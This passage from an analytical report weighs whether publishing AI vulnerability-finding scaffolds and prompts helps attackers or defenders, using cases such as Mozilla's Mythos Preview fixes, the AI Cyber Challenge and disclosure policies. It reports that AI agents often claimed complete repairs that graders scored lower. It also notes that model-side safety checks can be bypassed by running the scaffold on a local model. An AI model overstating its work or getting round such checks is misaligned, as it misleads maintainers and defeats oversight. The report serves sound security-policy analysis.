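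The Zhuhai operator maintains a tool called 1DayNews, which collects announcements of serious flaws from 17 sources, uses a DeepSeek model to pick out those that look exploitable, and sends him alerts. This is good evidence that attackers feed public disclosures to AI models. However, the disclosures concern individual flaws, and a network administrator could use the same tool to decide what to patch first.

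Forescout, another security company, found a change in attitudes toward AI on criminal forums in 2026. Experienced members who used to dismiss AI now coach newcomers in using it, and one forum administrator discussed PentestGPT, an open-source agent for penetration testing. Interest in models made for criminals has collapsed because forum members think commercial and open models are better. The posts Forescout describes are about penetration testing, fraud and malware, and do not mention searches for unknown flaws.

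Forescout's own experiment suggests what such a search could achieve. Its researchers ran RAPTOR, a public scaffold for finding vulnerabilities, on OpenNDS, a program behind the login pages of many Wi-Fi networks. RAPTOR produced 72 alerts and rejected 66 of them as false. Another agent tested the remaining six on a running copy of OpenNDS and rejected four. The last two were real and previously unknown. The researchers had already found a different new flaw, which RAPTOR missed, by giving Claude Opus 4.6 a short prompt in an ordinary programming agent. An attacker with access to Claude could therefore have found more flaws by also using RAPTOR, but would have found one without it.

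### Google's zero-day

On 11 May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers as moving from early experiments with AI to using it on an industrial scale. It reported the first known case of an attacker having a zero-day exploit that Google believes AI developed. Rowe's *Google Reports a First* (2026) explains that the exploit bypassed the second login check in a popular open-source tool for administering computers over the web. A criminal group planned to use it against many victims at once. Google alerted the tool's maintainers and thinks this may have prevented the attack.

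Google based its judgement on the style of the script, which was full of explanatory comments, was laid out like a textbook example, and included a made-up severity score. These are fairly convincing signs that a language model wrote the code. Google does not believe the model was its own Gemini.

Rowe also credits AI with finding the flaw, but the script's style can't show who found it, which scaffold the attackers used, or whether they had given the model a published workflow. The case shows that criminals have obtained a zero-day exploit with AI's help, but not whether any publication contributed. Google also reported strong interest in AI vulnerability discovery among groups associated with China and North Korea, which are among the attackers best able to develop their own methods.

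### When the details of a flaw are public

Attacks are much easier to connect with the publication of a finding. In the React2Shell case of December 2025, attackers were using the public proof of concept within hours, as McKee described for SC Media. Capable attackers might have written their own code, as he argues, but probably not all of them would have done so that quickly. The publication therefore very likely made some attacks happen sooner, though it is impossible to say how many it caused.

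PHP2Shell (October 2026) was a major flaw that AI discovered in the programming language PHP. Researchers raced to patch it while details leaked online and attempted attacks surged, according to *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster* (Booth, 2026).

The leak probably prompted many of these attempts, although some attackers may have found the flaw themselves. The surge in attempts does not show how many websites were compromised, if any. The title of Booth's article, published on 23 October, implies that no disaster had followed by then.

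In both cases, investigators could look for attempts to use a known flaw. If a discovery workflow leaked, they would have nothing comparable to look for.

### What the 1% figure measures

The most widely quoted contrary evidence is a count by the security company VulnCheck. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity examined 1,061 vulnerabilities that people had found with the help of AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them (1.3%), roughly the rate for all vulnerabilities in the period. With so few cases, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 0.8% to 2.2%. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses the company's restricted model to look for vulnerabilities in important software, had reported more than 23,000 findings. Only 126 of them had become published CVE entries, and attackers had exploited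 one.

Garrity compiled the list of 1,061 flaws from his own record of Glasswing reports and from data collected by a vulnerability research project at Berkeley. A flaw gets onto such a list because its finder reported it and mentioned AI, which an attacker has no reason to do. If an attacker exploits a flaw and investigators later discover the attack, the flaw is added to the list of exploited vulnerabilities, usually without any record of how the attacker found it. The 1.3% therefore measures how often attackers exploit flaws that researchers have announced as AI discoveries.

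If a published workflow helped criminals find and exploit 20 new flaws next year, and nobody learned how they had done it, the count of AI-discovered vulnerabilities would not change. The share of flaws exploited could even fall while attacks increased. If researchers used the same workflow to raise their own total from 1,000 flaws to 5,000, and attackers exploited 40 of these instead of 13, the share would drop from 1.3% to 0.8%. (These numbers are invented.) The FortiGate campaign, which involved 600 firewalls, adds nothing to the count because the attackers got in with weak passwords.

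The figure is also low because exploited vulnerabilities take time to reach VulnCheck's list. In the first half of 2026, the median time from publication was 80 days, down from 120 days in 2025. Many of the AI discoveries were probably less than 80 days old.

Other numbers from the same report are better evidence against a wave of AI-driven attacks. Attackers exploited about 200 vulnerabilities within 31 days of publication, a figure that held steady while the number of published vulnerabilities rose. The share of exploited vulnerabilities that attackers were using on or before the day of publication fell from 28.93% to 23.43%. If released agents had enabled thousands of criminals to find or exploit new flaws, both numbers should have risen. Garrity concludes that, for now, frontier models are more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. His data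 support that conclusion for the period up to June 2026, before the attack on Taiwan and the PHP leak. Because they count flaws rather than victims, they would not show whether agents had helped attackers use each exploit against more targets.

### Why causation is hard to show

Investigators usually see what an attacker did to a victim, but rarely what was running on the attacker's own computer. Most of the detailed accounts above exist because someone made a mistake. The FortiGate group left its plans on an unprotected server, the attackers in Thailand left folders open, and knaithe's agent published his files. Trend Micro learned about a group that compromised six government bodies in Mexico around New Year 2026 because the group's conversations with its AI agent were on an exposed server.

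Careless attackers are probably also the most likely to download a ready-made agent. A skilled group with private software and a secured server would not appear in these accounts, so the record may overstate how much attackers depend on released tools and miss many of the attacks. Hermes is particularly easy to notice because its control panel identifies itself to anyone who connects. With a single search, Hunt.io found 575 Hermes result files publicly accessible on the internet.

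This weakens Tenable's argument from its cases. Tenable compared the operators in Taiwan and Zhuhai with JadePuffer, which Happe and colleagues call the first documented ransomware operation carried out entirely by a language model. All three had strikingly similar abilities and no known connection, and Tenable concludes that free tools such as Hermes gave them a common way of working. That may well be true, but investigators who find attackers through traces of popular software will find attackers who use it, so the similarity may partly reflect how the cases were found.

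AWS points out that professional testers use most of the same open-source programs as attackers, so finding one on a network does not prove an attack. Even when investigators can identify a tool that attackers used, it may have made no difference, because a capable group could have written its own version and a less capable group can now ask a commercial model to write one. Showing that a publication caused an attack would require knowing what the attackers would have done without it, and their files rarely contain evidence of that.

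Happe and colleagues observe that a language model's actions are hard to explain even afterwards, which makes incidents harder to attribute. When an agent tries a particular technique, the idea may have come from its scaffold, a page it has just read, or its training data. The logs may show that it opened a page on GitHub, but not which of the thousands of write-ups in its training data influenced what it did next.

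## Have defenders gained from published methods?

Defenders have fixed large numbers of flaws with AI since 2025, but there are few clear cases of a maintainer or company doing so by running somebody else's published method. Such cases should be easier to find than attackers' use of published methods, because defenders have less reason to hide their tools. Most of the documented repairs came from teams using systems they had built themselves, or from software makers who also had private help from an AI developer.

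### Results of the AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge should offer the best evidence, because its finalists released complete systems that both find and patch flaws. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 flaws planted for the final (86%) and patched 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, the entrants had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. The finalists also found 18 real flaws and patched 11 of them. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch.

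DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines the $152 cost per task as the cost per success, and a success could be a proof of concept, a patch, a verdict on someone else's bug report, or a bundle linking these together. The teams spent $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on language models. If DARPA simply divided that total by the number of successes, it counted about 2,360 of them. The teams found 72 distinct flaws (54 planted and 18 real), at about $5,000 each. Their systems patched 54 of the 72, at about $6,600 per patched flaw. One team working alone would have spent less, since all seven searched the same programs, but these figures exclude the cost of two years of engineering.

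In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) ran standard fuzzers on the same programs under ideal conditions and found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The finalists' systems found 22 that the fuzzers had missed, mainly because language models could work out what kind of input a program expected. Reliability mattered just as much. The systems that came second and third stopped working partway through the 143-hour final, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied only basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

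In *Hack to the Future*, Woeste recounts that engineers eventually reproduced 27 candidate flaws, but maintainers had already fixed some and did not regard others as security problems. Apache POI, for example, warns users to expect any kind of error when it processes a document, so a bug that only causes an error does not count as a security problem.

### Adoption since the release

All seven systems are now public, but *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which examined the code more than six months after the final, called them "largely unusable outside their original teams". The teams had written them for the contest's cloud service, which closed after the final. Atlantis, the winner, needed more than 20 virtual machines. Nobody could easily combine the best patching component from one system with the best fuzzer from another. Four teams, however, had added a version or a guide for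 running their system locally.

Chin and colleagues built OSS-CRS to remove these obstacles. It runs such systems on a single machine, limits the cost of their model use, and accepts any of the more than 1,000 projects already set up for OSS-Fuzz. Adapting each of three bug-finding parts of Atlantis took the researchers between one and just over four working days. They then searched eight projects for up to 24 hours each, with a limit of $50 per search for model use, and found ten previously unknown bugs, three of high severity. Maintainers had fixed three of the ten when the paper appeared.

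This shows that a released system can be made to work after its original infrastructure is gone, but it doesn't show that outsiders could do it. Many of the researchers work at Georgia Tech, one of the institutions behind Team Atlanta, and Woeste credits the later discoveries made with OSS-CRS to Team Atlanta itself. Somebody who had never seen the code would probably need much longer than four days.

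Cybersecurity Dive reported that, by March 2026, the other finalists had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Linux, Android and SQLite. DARPA had set aside $1.4 million to reward this work and paid out $830,000. FuzzingBrain, which finished fourth, lists 62 discoveries of its own. Maintainers gained from these searches, but here too the teams could have run their systems without publishing them.

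Companies that run critical infrastructure have been slow to take part. Theori, which came third, had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Some companies thought their human staff were sufficient, and others could not get permission. Theori has turned its technology into Xint, the commercial product that later found the nginx flaws, so the version it sells is presumably much more advanced than the one anybody can download. Trail of Bits built a new system for medical devices because its contest system did not suit their software, which usually comes without readable source code.

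The Open Source Security Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, has taken over hosting OSS-CRS and FuzzingBrain and accepted a third tool. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) presents this as a way to make the contest's results usable in practice. The move should help maintainers, but it will also help attackers, who would have faced the same defunct cloud service if they had downloaded Atlantis in 2025.

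### Defenders who used other people's work

The contest provides something closer to direct evidence, because some projects fixed bugs before anyone had reported them. Woeste thinks this was probably because the teams had already given the projects small test programs that connect a fuzzer to the code, and these had found the same bugs again. The maintainers could run these programs with their existing tools and did not need a new AI system.

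Sashiko, a system that reviews proposed changes to the Linux kernel, is a clear case of defenders building on published prompts. The developer Chris Mason had released a set of prompts for reviewing kernel code, and Sashiko added several stages that loosely imitate human review. According to *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, it found 53% of 1,000 recent bugs when it used Gemini 3.1 Pro. Developers had already identified these bugs, so the test indicates what Sashiko might have caught in advance, not how many flaws it has actually kept out of the kernel. The 53% figure also does not measure false alarms.

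In an experiment, the security company Forescout also used RAPTOR, a public scaffold, to find two previously unknown flaws in a Wi-Fi login program.

The largest documented gains are in Firefox. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mozilla's engineers first fixed bugs that Anthropic had sent them in February, then built their own scaffold on top of their fuzzing system. They describe their early prompts as "not dissimilar" to ones that were already public. The basic instruction has hardly changed since. It tells the model that there is a bug in a particular part of the code and asks it to find the bug and build a test case.

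Publication may have helped Mozilla get started. But Mozilla also had advantages that a volunteer who copies the prompts does not: Anthropic's private reports, early access to Mythos Preview, years of investment in fuzzing, and more than 100 people who contributed code to the effort.

### Better methods or better models?

Mozilla's figures also suggest that its results depended heavily on a stronger model. PPC Land's *the firefox security harness that fixed 271 bugs no one had found* reports that Anthropic found 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in two weeks in February with Claude Opus 4.6, and that Mozilla then used the same model for its own first searches. By April, Mythos Preview accounted for roughly 310 of the 423 fixes, while other models in the same scaffold accounted for fewer than 40.

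That ratio of about eight to one probably exaggerates the difference between the models. Mozilla was moving from small experiments to large parallel searches during the same months, and it has not published a comparison of two models on the same files with the same budget. Opus 4.6 might have found many of the same bugs in a search of that size. *How Mozilla Fixed 500 Security Bugs with Claude Mythos* (Vo, 2026) reports that Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead gives much of the credit to the pipeline.

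The strongest models seem to matter most for showing that bugs can be exploited, a step that defenders can often skip. ndurner (2026) quotes a report by the internet company Cloudflare, which tried several models in the same scaffold. Mythos combined minor bugs into a serious attack, while the other models found interesting bugs but left open whether an attacker could exploit them. Mozilla assumes that any serious memory error could be exploitable and fixes it, generally without building an exploit to check. A maintainer who works this way can get much of the benefit from a published method and a generally available model.

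The experience of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, supports this. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, reported in May 2026 that people were using AI tools to find many new problems, and that none of these findings came from Mythos. Only a few months earlier, according to Chin and colleagues, the project had closed its bug bounty programme because unconfirmed AI-written reports were overwhelming its reviewers.

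A single search is not enough, even with a good method. Cloudflare reports in its guide to building a scaffold that one run of its early version found only about half the bugs that several runs would have found, and that the bugs it found tended to be the simpler ones.

### Repair is slower than discovery

Finding more flaws protects users only if somebody fixes them. Anthropic sent 5,087 reports to 680 open-source projects. By 2 November 2026 it knew of 629 patches, which covered only about 12% of the reported flaws.

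The final share will be higher, because patches take time and some of the reports were only days old on that date. Suppose a company reports 100 flaws in its first month, 200 in its second, and so on up to 1,200 in its twelfth, and maintainers patch every flaw exactly six months after the report. At the end of the year they will have patched only 2,100 of 7,800, or 27%, although they will eventually patch them all. A better measure would be the share patched among reports at least six months old.

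Some reports will never need a patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 reports to maintainers without an independent check, and warns that these may include false alarms. Other reports describe flaws that somebody had already reported or that the maintainers have decided not to fix. Anthropic may also not know about every patch.

These explanations do not remove the problem. Outside security firms had checked the other 1,862 reports, and even if all 629 patches were for flaws in that group, maintainers would have fixed only 34% of them. Findings also wait for review before they are reported. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 possible findings, and the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic describes this human review as the step that limits how many flaws it can report.

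Smaller projects have achieved higher rates.

| Source of the findings | Flaws | Known patches | Share patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
| Team Atlanta, using OSS-CRS | 25 | 9 | 36% |
| FuzzingBrain | 62 | 36 | 58% |

The reports differ in age and severity, so the table is not a fair comparison. Still, helping maintainers with 25 flaws is easier than helping them with 5,000, and Chin and colleagues checked the patches by hand before sending them.

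These figures weaken the case for releasing more tools that only find flaws. If a small project receives 20 valid reports a month and can fix five, its backlog grows by 15 a month. A tool that doubles the number of valid reports raises that growth to 35, though it may help the maintainers choose which flaws to fix first. Doubling their repair rate instead would fix five more flaws a month. FFmpeg's maintainers made a related complaint when Google sent them valid bug reports without patches, calling the reports "CVE slop".

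Withholding tools that find vulnerabilities would not remove the flaws, and attackers may have their own tools. A project staffed like Mozilla can also fix what it finds. Maintainers can at least choose when to run a search themselves, while reports from outsiders arrive even when nobody has time to read them.

### Can AI systems write the repairs?

AI systems can produce patches quickly, but many are wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code, running a model from early 2025, a proof of concept for each planted flaw from the contest and asked it for a fix. Its patches passed every automatic check for 53 of the 63 flaws, but human reviewers rejected 20 of those 53. Some patches stopped the crash without correcting its cause, and others changed what the program did or introduced a new bug. Accuracy among the contest systems ranged from 23% to 100%. The more accurate systems tended to test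 a patch against several proofs of concept, run a fuzzer on the patched program, or have a model criticise the patch.

*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) compared attack and repair using newer models. Two of the researchers had also worked on *The Oracle's Gambit*, the game about how long a head start a lab should give defenders. The comparison provides evidence about the abilities that anyone building such a game has to assume.

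The researchers used five software environments whose flaws were not public, so the models could not recall or look up a published answer. Four contained flaws the researchers had investigated, including some they had reported privately that were still unpatched. The fifth was a protocol variant they had built. Seven combinations of model and scaffold had up to three hours to write an exploit or a repair. Programs, not language models, graded each attempt from 0 to 1.

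| Environment | Attack score | Repair score | Repair minus attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.500 | +0.167 |
| B | 0.324 | 0.379 | +0.055 |
| C | 0.190 | 0.000 | −0.190 |
| D0 | 0.333 | 0.000 | −0.333 |
| D1 | 0.603 | 0.083 | −0.520 |

Repair scored higher than attack in two environments and lower in three. Results also varied by system. Claude Opus 5 scored higher for attack (0.600) than for repair (0.217), while GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher for repair (0.233) than for attack (0.133). Because a repair must also keep the program working, a repair score below the attack score does not directly measure how far defenders are behind, though real maintainers face the same extra requirement.

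Heldt and colleagues also tested three systems on 209 memory flaws that were already public. GPT-5.5 succeeded at 201 attacks and 178 repairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 at 167 and 120. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded at 161 attacks and 175 repairs, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-5.5 made 40 more attacks work than GPT-5.3-Codex, but only three more repairs. If this pattern is common, a published scaffold will become more useful for attack than for repair as users install newer models. However, an attack counted as successful if it produced observable signs of the flaw. That is closer to a proof of concept than to a break-in, and defenders also need proofs of concept. Repair scored higher than attack in two sets of cryptographic tasks, by 0.596 and 0.204.

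Hints about the flaw's location raised the agents' repair scores by 0.11 to 0.19 in three of the five nonpublic environments. In a small follow-up with GPT-6 Sol, hints improved one of nine repairs and left the other eight unchanged. They improved one of seven attacks and made two worse. This is weak evidence that location details help defenders at least as much as attackers, and a single different result could reverse it.

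The most important results show that blocking one exploit is weak evidence of a complete repair. Heldt and colleagues looked at 524 intervals in which the original exploit had stopped working and the software did not change between tests. In 92 of them (18%), at least one other exploit still worked. The intervals include unfinished work as well as submitted patches, and many come from the same sessions, so 18% is not an estimate of how often a finished patch fails.

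In a separate experiment, an AI attacker could read the defender's patch and respond to it. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code, but a round also counted as a win for the attacker if the patch failed to build or broke the program. Heldt and colleagues examined only five rounds closely enough to see what had happened to the patch, so it is unknown how many of the 115 wins were successful attacks on a working repair.

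The agents' assessments of their own repairs were also unreliable. In nine of the 12 nonpublic cases in which an agent reported a complete repair, the graders gave the repair less than full marks. A maintainer who trusts such a report could close a serious bug before it is fully fixed.

The researchers chose software they knew well and models that had done well on earlier security tests, so the results do not represent software or AI systems in general. They tested agents working alone and did not compare agents that had a published method with agents that did not. The study therefore cannot show who gains from publishing a method, but it identifies repair as the task where defenders most need better methods.

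### Releases that favour defenders

A component that only writes and checks patches is of little use to an attacker, because its user must already have a proof of concept for the flaw. Chin and colleagues built one for OSS-CRS. It prompts a model for a fix, rebuilds the program, reruns the proof of concept, and then runs the project's own tests. OSS-CRS keeps repair separate from search, so researchers can improve and distribute the repair component without adding to the search component. Anthropic released search and repair together in its *Defending Code Reference Harness*.

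Software that checks findings is less clearly defensive because, as Fort's test suggested, it also helps attackers who rely on small models. Checking that a patch works mainly helps defenders. The check should try several different attacks, because a second exploit succeeded in the 92 intervals. The AI Cyber Challenge similarly scored each patch against the proofs of concept from all seven teams.

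Tools that review code before release, such as Sashiko, can also catch flaws before they reach users, so no one has to install an update. Attackers can run the same tool on older code, but only the project's developers can reject a faulty change. Mozilla plans to scan changes to Firefox this way.

Companies that run critical infrastructure have their own reason to want repair tools. They often use customised equipment, and they struggle to test patches on it or cannot install them at all. Andrew Carney, who ran the contest for DARPA, told Cybersecurity Dive that he spends much of his conversations with these companies discussing the competing systems' ability to validate a fix.

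## What do AI developers publish about their methods, and what do they hold back?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all published rules for disclosing the flaws that their AI systems find, but none of these rules covers the methods used to find them. The companies decide case by case whether to release prompts, scaffold code or transcripts, often without giving a reason. Their practices can also change quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic described its search workflow only in prose, but by the start of June it had published prompts and code for the same kind of search.

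The table compares the main public releases of these three companies with those of two security firms, AISLE and XBOW, which sell AI systems for finding flaws.

| Company | Workflow | Prompts | Scaffold code | Transcripts | Findings and exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Detailed | Released | Released, without an exploit stage | Not released | Exploit walk-throughs for patched flaws |
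| OpenAI | Outline | Built into a product | General agent only | Not released | Counts and some targets; proofs of concept go to maintainers |
| Google | Detailed in 2024, brief since | Not released | Not released | Extracts | Account of a repaired flaw |
| AISLE | Outline | Described for one experiment | Not released | Extracts from one experiment | Accounts of repaired flaws |
| XBOW | Outline, with some techniques in detail | Not released | Not released | Extracts | Accounts of repaired flaws |

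### Anthropic's move from prose to code

Carlini and colleagues wrote their April post to show researchers and security staff exactly how they had tested Mythos Preview. They paraphrased the prompt that starts a search and quoted the one that checks a bug report, but left out the scaffold code without explaining why. They said they withheld the details of most findings because more than 99% were still unpatched. They instead published hash commitments, which are fingerprints of the withheld documents that will let readers verify later that the documents have not changed.

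The post still revealed some details about the unpatched flaws. One was in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps a cloud provider's customers apart when they share a computer. Carlini and colleagues withheld the product's name, but they disclosed that it was in production use, that it was written in a memory-safe language (one designed to prevent errors like the one in Ana's library), and that the flaw was in an operation exempt from that protection. Few products fit this description, so anyone with a capable agent has fewer places to search. The risk may have been small, since Mythos Preview had failed to build a working exploit for this flaw. Carlini and colleagues did not say how they decided these details were safe to publish.

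Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of 22 May, announced that security teams at qualifying customers could now request the tools that Anthropic and its partners had used with Mythos Preview. These included skills (reusable instructions for the model), a scaffold, and a threat-model builder, which maps a program and identifies likely targets for attack. Anthropic said the aim was to help defenders get good results from publicly available models without a long set-up.

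Anthropic created the public repository for its *Defending Code Reference Harness* on the same day. By 1 June, 133 users had starred it, according to an index of open-source projects. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) still described the company's tools as available on request to trusted security teams. Those tools may not be identical to the ones in the repository, though both sets contain skills, a scaffold and a way of building threat models. Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* offers the open-source tools to all security teams. None of these announcements explains why Anthropic dropped the restriction.

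The public scaffold is more elaborate than the one in the April post. One agent reads the code and divides it into areas, which several others search in parallel. Each must find an input that crashes the program three times out of three. A separate agent then tries to reproduce the crash in a fresh container, using only the proof of concept from the search agent. Other agents discard duplicates and write the report. Another command produces a patch, and a new agent then looks for a way around it. This last check addresses the weakness that Heldt and colleagues measured, in which a repair stopped one exploit but a second still worked.

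Anthropic's staff also teach the method in person. In *Using LLMs to Secure Source Code*, Yan (2026) showed a public engineering conference a workflow for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, with a worked example for people with no security background.

### Anthropic's rules for findings

Anthropic does have a written rule for individual flaws, and it will soon become much stricter on maintainers. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets new deadlines for flaws the company reports from 1 January 2027. The table compares these with the other two developers' deadlines.

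| Policy | Deadline for publishing details if there is no patch | Usual wait after a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, reports before 2027 | 90 days | 45 days |
| Anthropic, reports from 2027 | 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws, 45 for others | 30 days |
| OpenAI | None fixed | None fixed |
| Google's Project Zero | 90 days | 30 days |

Anthropic says it waits after a patch to give users time to install it. In the policy, Anthropic gives no specific reason for cutting the 90 days to 30, and refers only generally to the pace and scale of AI discovery. The risk that others will find the same flaws is a plausible reason, but maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic had reported by November. If they continue at that pace and Anthropic keeps to its new deadlines, it will publish details of many unpatched flaws.

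Anthropic may not keep to its disclosure deadlines. The security company VulnCheck found in June 2026 that Anthropic had not disclosed ten findings that were past the 90-day deadline, and that 168 more would reach it within 30 days. VulnCheck also objected that the policy contradicted itself by promising details as soon as a patch was out and then promising to wait 45 days. The new version of the policy has the same wording with different numbers. Presumably the first promise refers to basic information for defenders and the second to full technical details, but the policy doesn't say this, and Anthropic could easily add it.

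The policy allows several exceptions. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days, and the deadline drops to seven days if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. These rules apply to findings, and the policy does not address whether Anthropic should publish its scaffold.

### OpenAI's policy, agent and five-stage plan

When OpenAI introduced a disclosure policy in June 2025, it said coordinated disclosure would become necessary as AI systems got better at finding and repairing flaws. The current version, OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), keeps reports private by default. OpenAI needs the maintainer's agreement to publish anything unless attackers are already using the flaw, the maintainer does not respond or act, or one of a few other exceptions applies. A security engineer reviews every report. The policy mentions AI analysis, fuzzing and manual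 audits only as possible sources of findings, and has no rule about publishing these methods.

OpenAI releases its methods mostly as a product. Its security agent, first called Aardvark and later Codex Security, works out what could threaten a project, scans the code, tries to trigger suspected flaws in an isolated environment and proposes patches. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), the June 2026 update to the Codex Security plugin applies what the company has learned from its own and its customers' use of the models. Customers therefore benefit from the method, but OpenAI's announcements explain much less about how it works than Anthropic's documentation does.

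The company shared more about its findings. The Hacker News (2026) listed 34 vulnerabilities in FreeBSD, ten exploitable ones in Apple's Safari browser and five in the part of Google Chrome that runs JavaScript. Attackers learn very little from seeing Safari named, because every serious attacker already studies it. The OpenBSD entry was more specific, giving the component, the type of mistake and its age. That is enough for an attacker to set an AI agent looking for the flaw, so the risk of publishing it depended heavily on whether users already had the patch.

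ChatAI's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Push With New Patch the Planet Initiative* (2026) reports that OpenAI plans to publish its research methods and security workflows as fixes come out. A language model helped write that article, which is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI has promised this.

In October 2026 OpenAI proposed a five-stage plan for critical flaws in widely used software. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes the stages:

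1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and build a fix, then use frontier models to look for ways around it.
2. Selected organisations get advance notice. A hosting company might test a temporary protection, for example, and a security vendor might write a filter.
3. Governments join the response.
4. Maintainers extend the warning to more distributors and operators.
5. After the patch is out, the responders publish guidance and help people install it.

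The maintainers decide who hears first, based on how far an organisation can protect others, how long it needs to prepare, and whether it can keep a secret. Each participant receives only what its job requires, which may be a description of suspicious network traffic or a working proof of concept. As Zorz reports it, the plan covers findings but not methods, even though its first stage relies on a method. It contains no guidance for researchers on whether to share a good way of getting a model to defeat patches.

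The plan grew out of the response to the PHP flaws that became known as PHP2Shell. OpenAI's post of 21 October, *Patch the Planet*, credits the security firm Calif with finding one of them using GPT-5.6 Sol, and Wiz with finding both independently. The responders kept the flaws secret for about two months. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, calls the process a model of cooperation in some ways but writes that it broke down "at the moment of truth". Many websites went offline as a precaution before the patches arrived. A leak was always likely, since two teams had found the same flaw, a large coalition knew about it, and two months was a long time to keep it secret.

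### Google and the security firms

Google was the most open of the large developers in 2024, when it described the designs of Naptime and Big Sleep. Its team argued that tests without suitable tools underestimate what models can do, which is a scientific reason for describing the tools. Google gave no reason for keeping the code private. It has since said less about its methods. When it announced the first 20 flaws reported by Big Sleep in August 2025, it named the affected projects but gave little detail about how the system found the flaws.

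Google's reporting policy also covers only findings, but it differs from Anthropic's in how it announces them. Since July 2025, Project Zero has run a trial in which it announces, about a week after reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the deadline expires. It withholds the flaw's type and location. Big Sleep joined the trial. The announcements are meant to alert companies that build on the affected software and might not otherwise learn that a fix is coming.

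Anthropic's April post did the reverse with the virtual machine monitor, describing the mistake but not naming the product. Naming only the product, as Google did, reveals less about a flaw in a browser with millions of lines of code than it could about one in a small library. Vidoc spent $30 per file repeating Anthropic's discoveries. At that rate, someone who knows that a 50-file library contains a flaw could search all of it for $1,500.

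AISLE has published Fort's experiment with small models and an outline of how its own system divides the work, but not the system itself. XBOW's agent tests web applications by attacking them, as a penetration tester would. The company has released a set of practice targets that other developers can use to test their agents. It also sometimes explains a technique in detail. In 2025 it described how switching between two different models within one conversation raised its agent's success rate on a fixed set of tests from 25% to 55%. Competitors and attackers can both copy that idea in an afternoon. Neither firm has offered a security reason for keeping its scaffold private, but both have a sufficient commercial reason, because they sell what the scaffold does.

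### Describing a method now and releasing the code later

Anthropic in effect delayed releasing its code by a little over six weeks, from its 7 April post to the creation of the public repository on 22 May. For most of that time, its partners had ready-made tools while everyone else had only a page describing the workflow. The delay probably did not stop skilled attackers, because the workflow was simple enough for them to rebuild from the description. It probably made more difference to people who could not easily build a scaffold themselves, including unskilled attackers and volunteers who maintain small projects.

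Delaying publication makes more sense for an elaborate system that few people could reproduce, but the delay should give defenders time to use the system. Withholding the code from everyone for three months doesn't help them. A method has no patch to wait for, so the delay should be counted from when maintainers receive the tool and can begin repairing what it finds.

The condition for ending the delay is another difficulty. In May, Anthropic promised to publish much more detail about what it had learned, but only after users had widely installed the patches for Mythos Preview's discoveries. It did not give a date or say what share of patches would be enough. At the rate maintainers have been working, the patches might not be widely installed for years, and outsiders could not tell whether the company was waiting or had changed its mind. A fixed date would avoid this, although VulnCheck's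 figures show that a company can miss one.

Leaking a method before its planned publication does less harm than leaking a finding early. If the scaffold leaks a month early, attackers gain a month, but they still have to find a flaw, write an exploit and choose a target before they can break into anything. An early leak of a critical flaw in PHP is much worse because the targets are already known. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Madhavapeddy's view that the remedy for shrinking embargoes is to patch and release faster, but a method would not be safe to leak however fast developers patched.

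### Leaving out the part that builds exploits

The public version of Anthropic's scaffold has no stage that writes a working exploit. Carlini and colleagues mention that researchers had built scaffolds that let Mythos Preview turn vulnerabilities into exploits without human help, but Anthropic left these out of the release and doesn't explain why in the documentation. One possible reason is caution. Another is that people who repair their own code seldom need an exploit, as Mozilla's practice with Firefox shows.

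The omission is partial. One agent writes an analysis of how dangerous each flaw is, including what control it would give an attacker, whether an attacker could reach it and how the attack might escalate. Maintainers need this analysis to decide what to fix first, but it would also be a good first draft of a plan for writing the exploit.

How much protection remains depends on the model the reader uses. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never turned a flaw into a working exploit, so an attacker running the scaffold with a model like it would have been left with crashes and few, if any, exploits. As models of Mythos Preview's class become generally available, readers will be able to ask one to recreate the missing stage, even if nobody leaks it.

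As a second safeguard, Anthropic has checks that block dangerous security work on Claude, and the documentation links to a description of them. Because of these checks, Claude may refuse when an attacker runs the scaffold with it. They have no effect once somebody has adapted the code to a model on their own computer.

Small projects lose very little when publishers leave exploits out, because they still get the search, verification and patching methods. They may have more trouble convincing a sceptical colleague that a bug matters, but a repeatable crash is usually enough. This makes partial release easier to defend than either alternative, at least while publicly available models remain poor at writing exploits.

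### Sharing only with approved defenders

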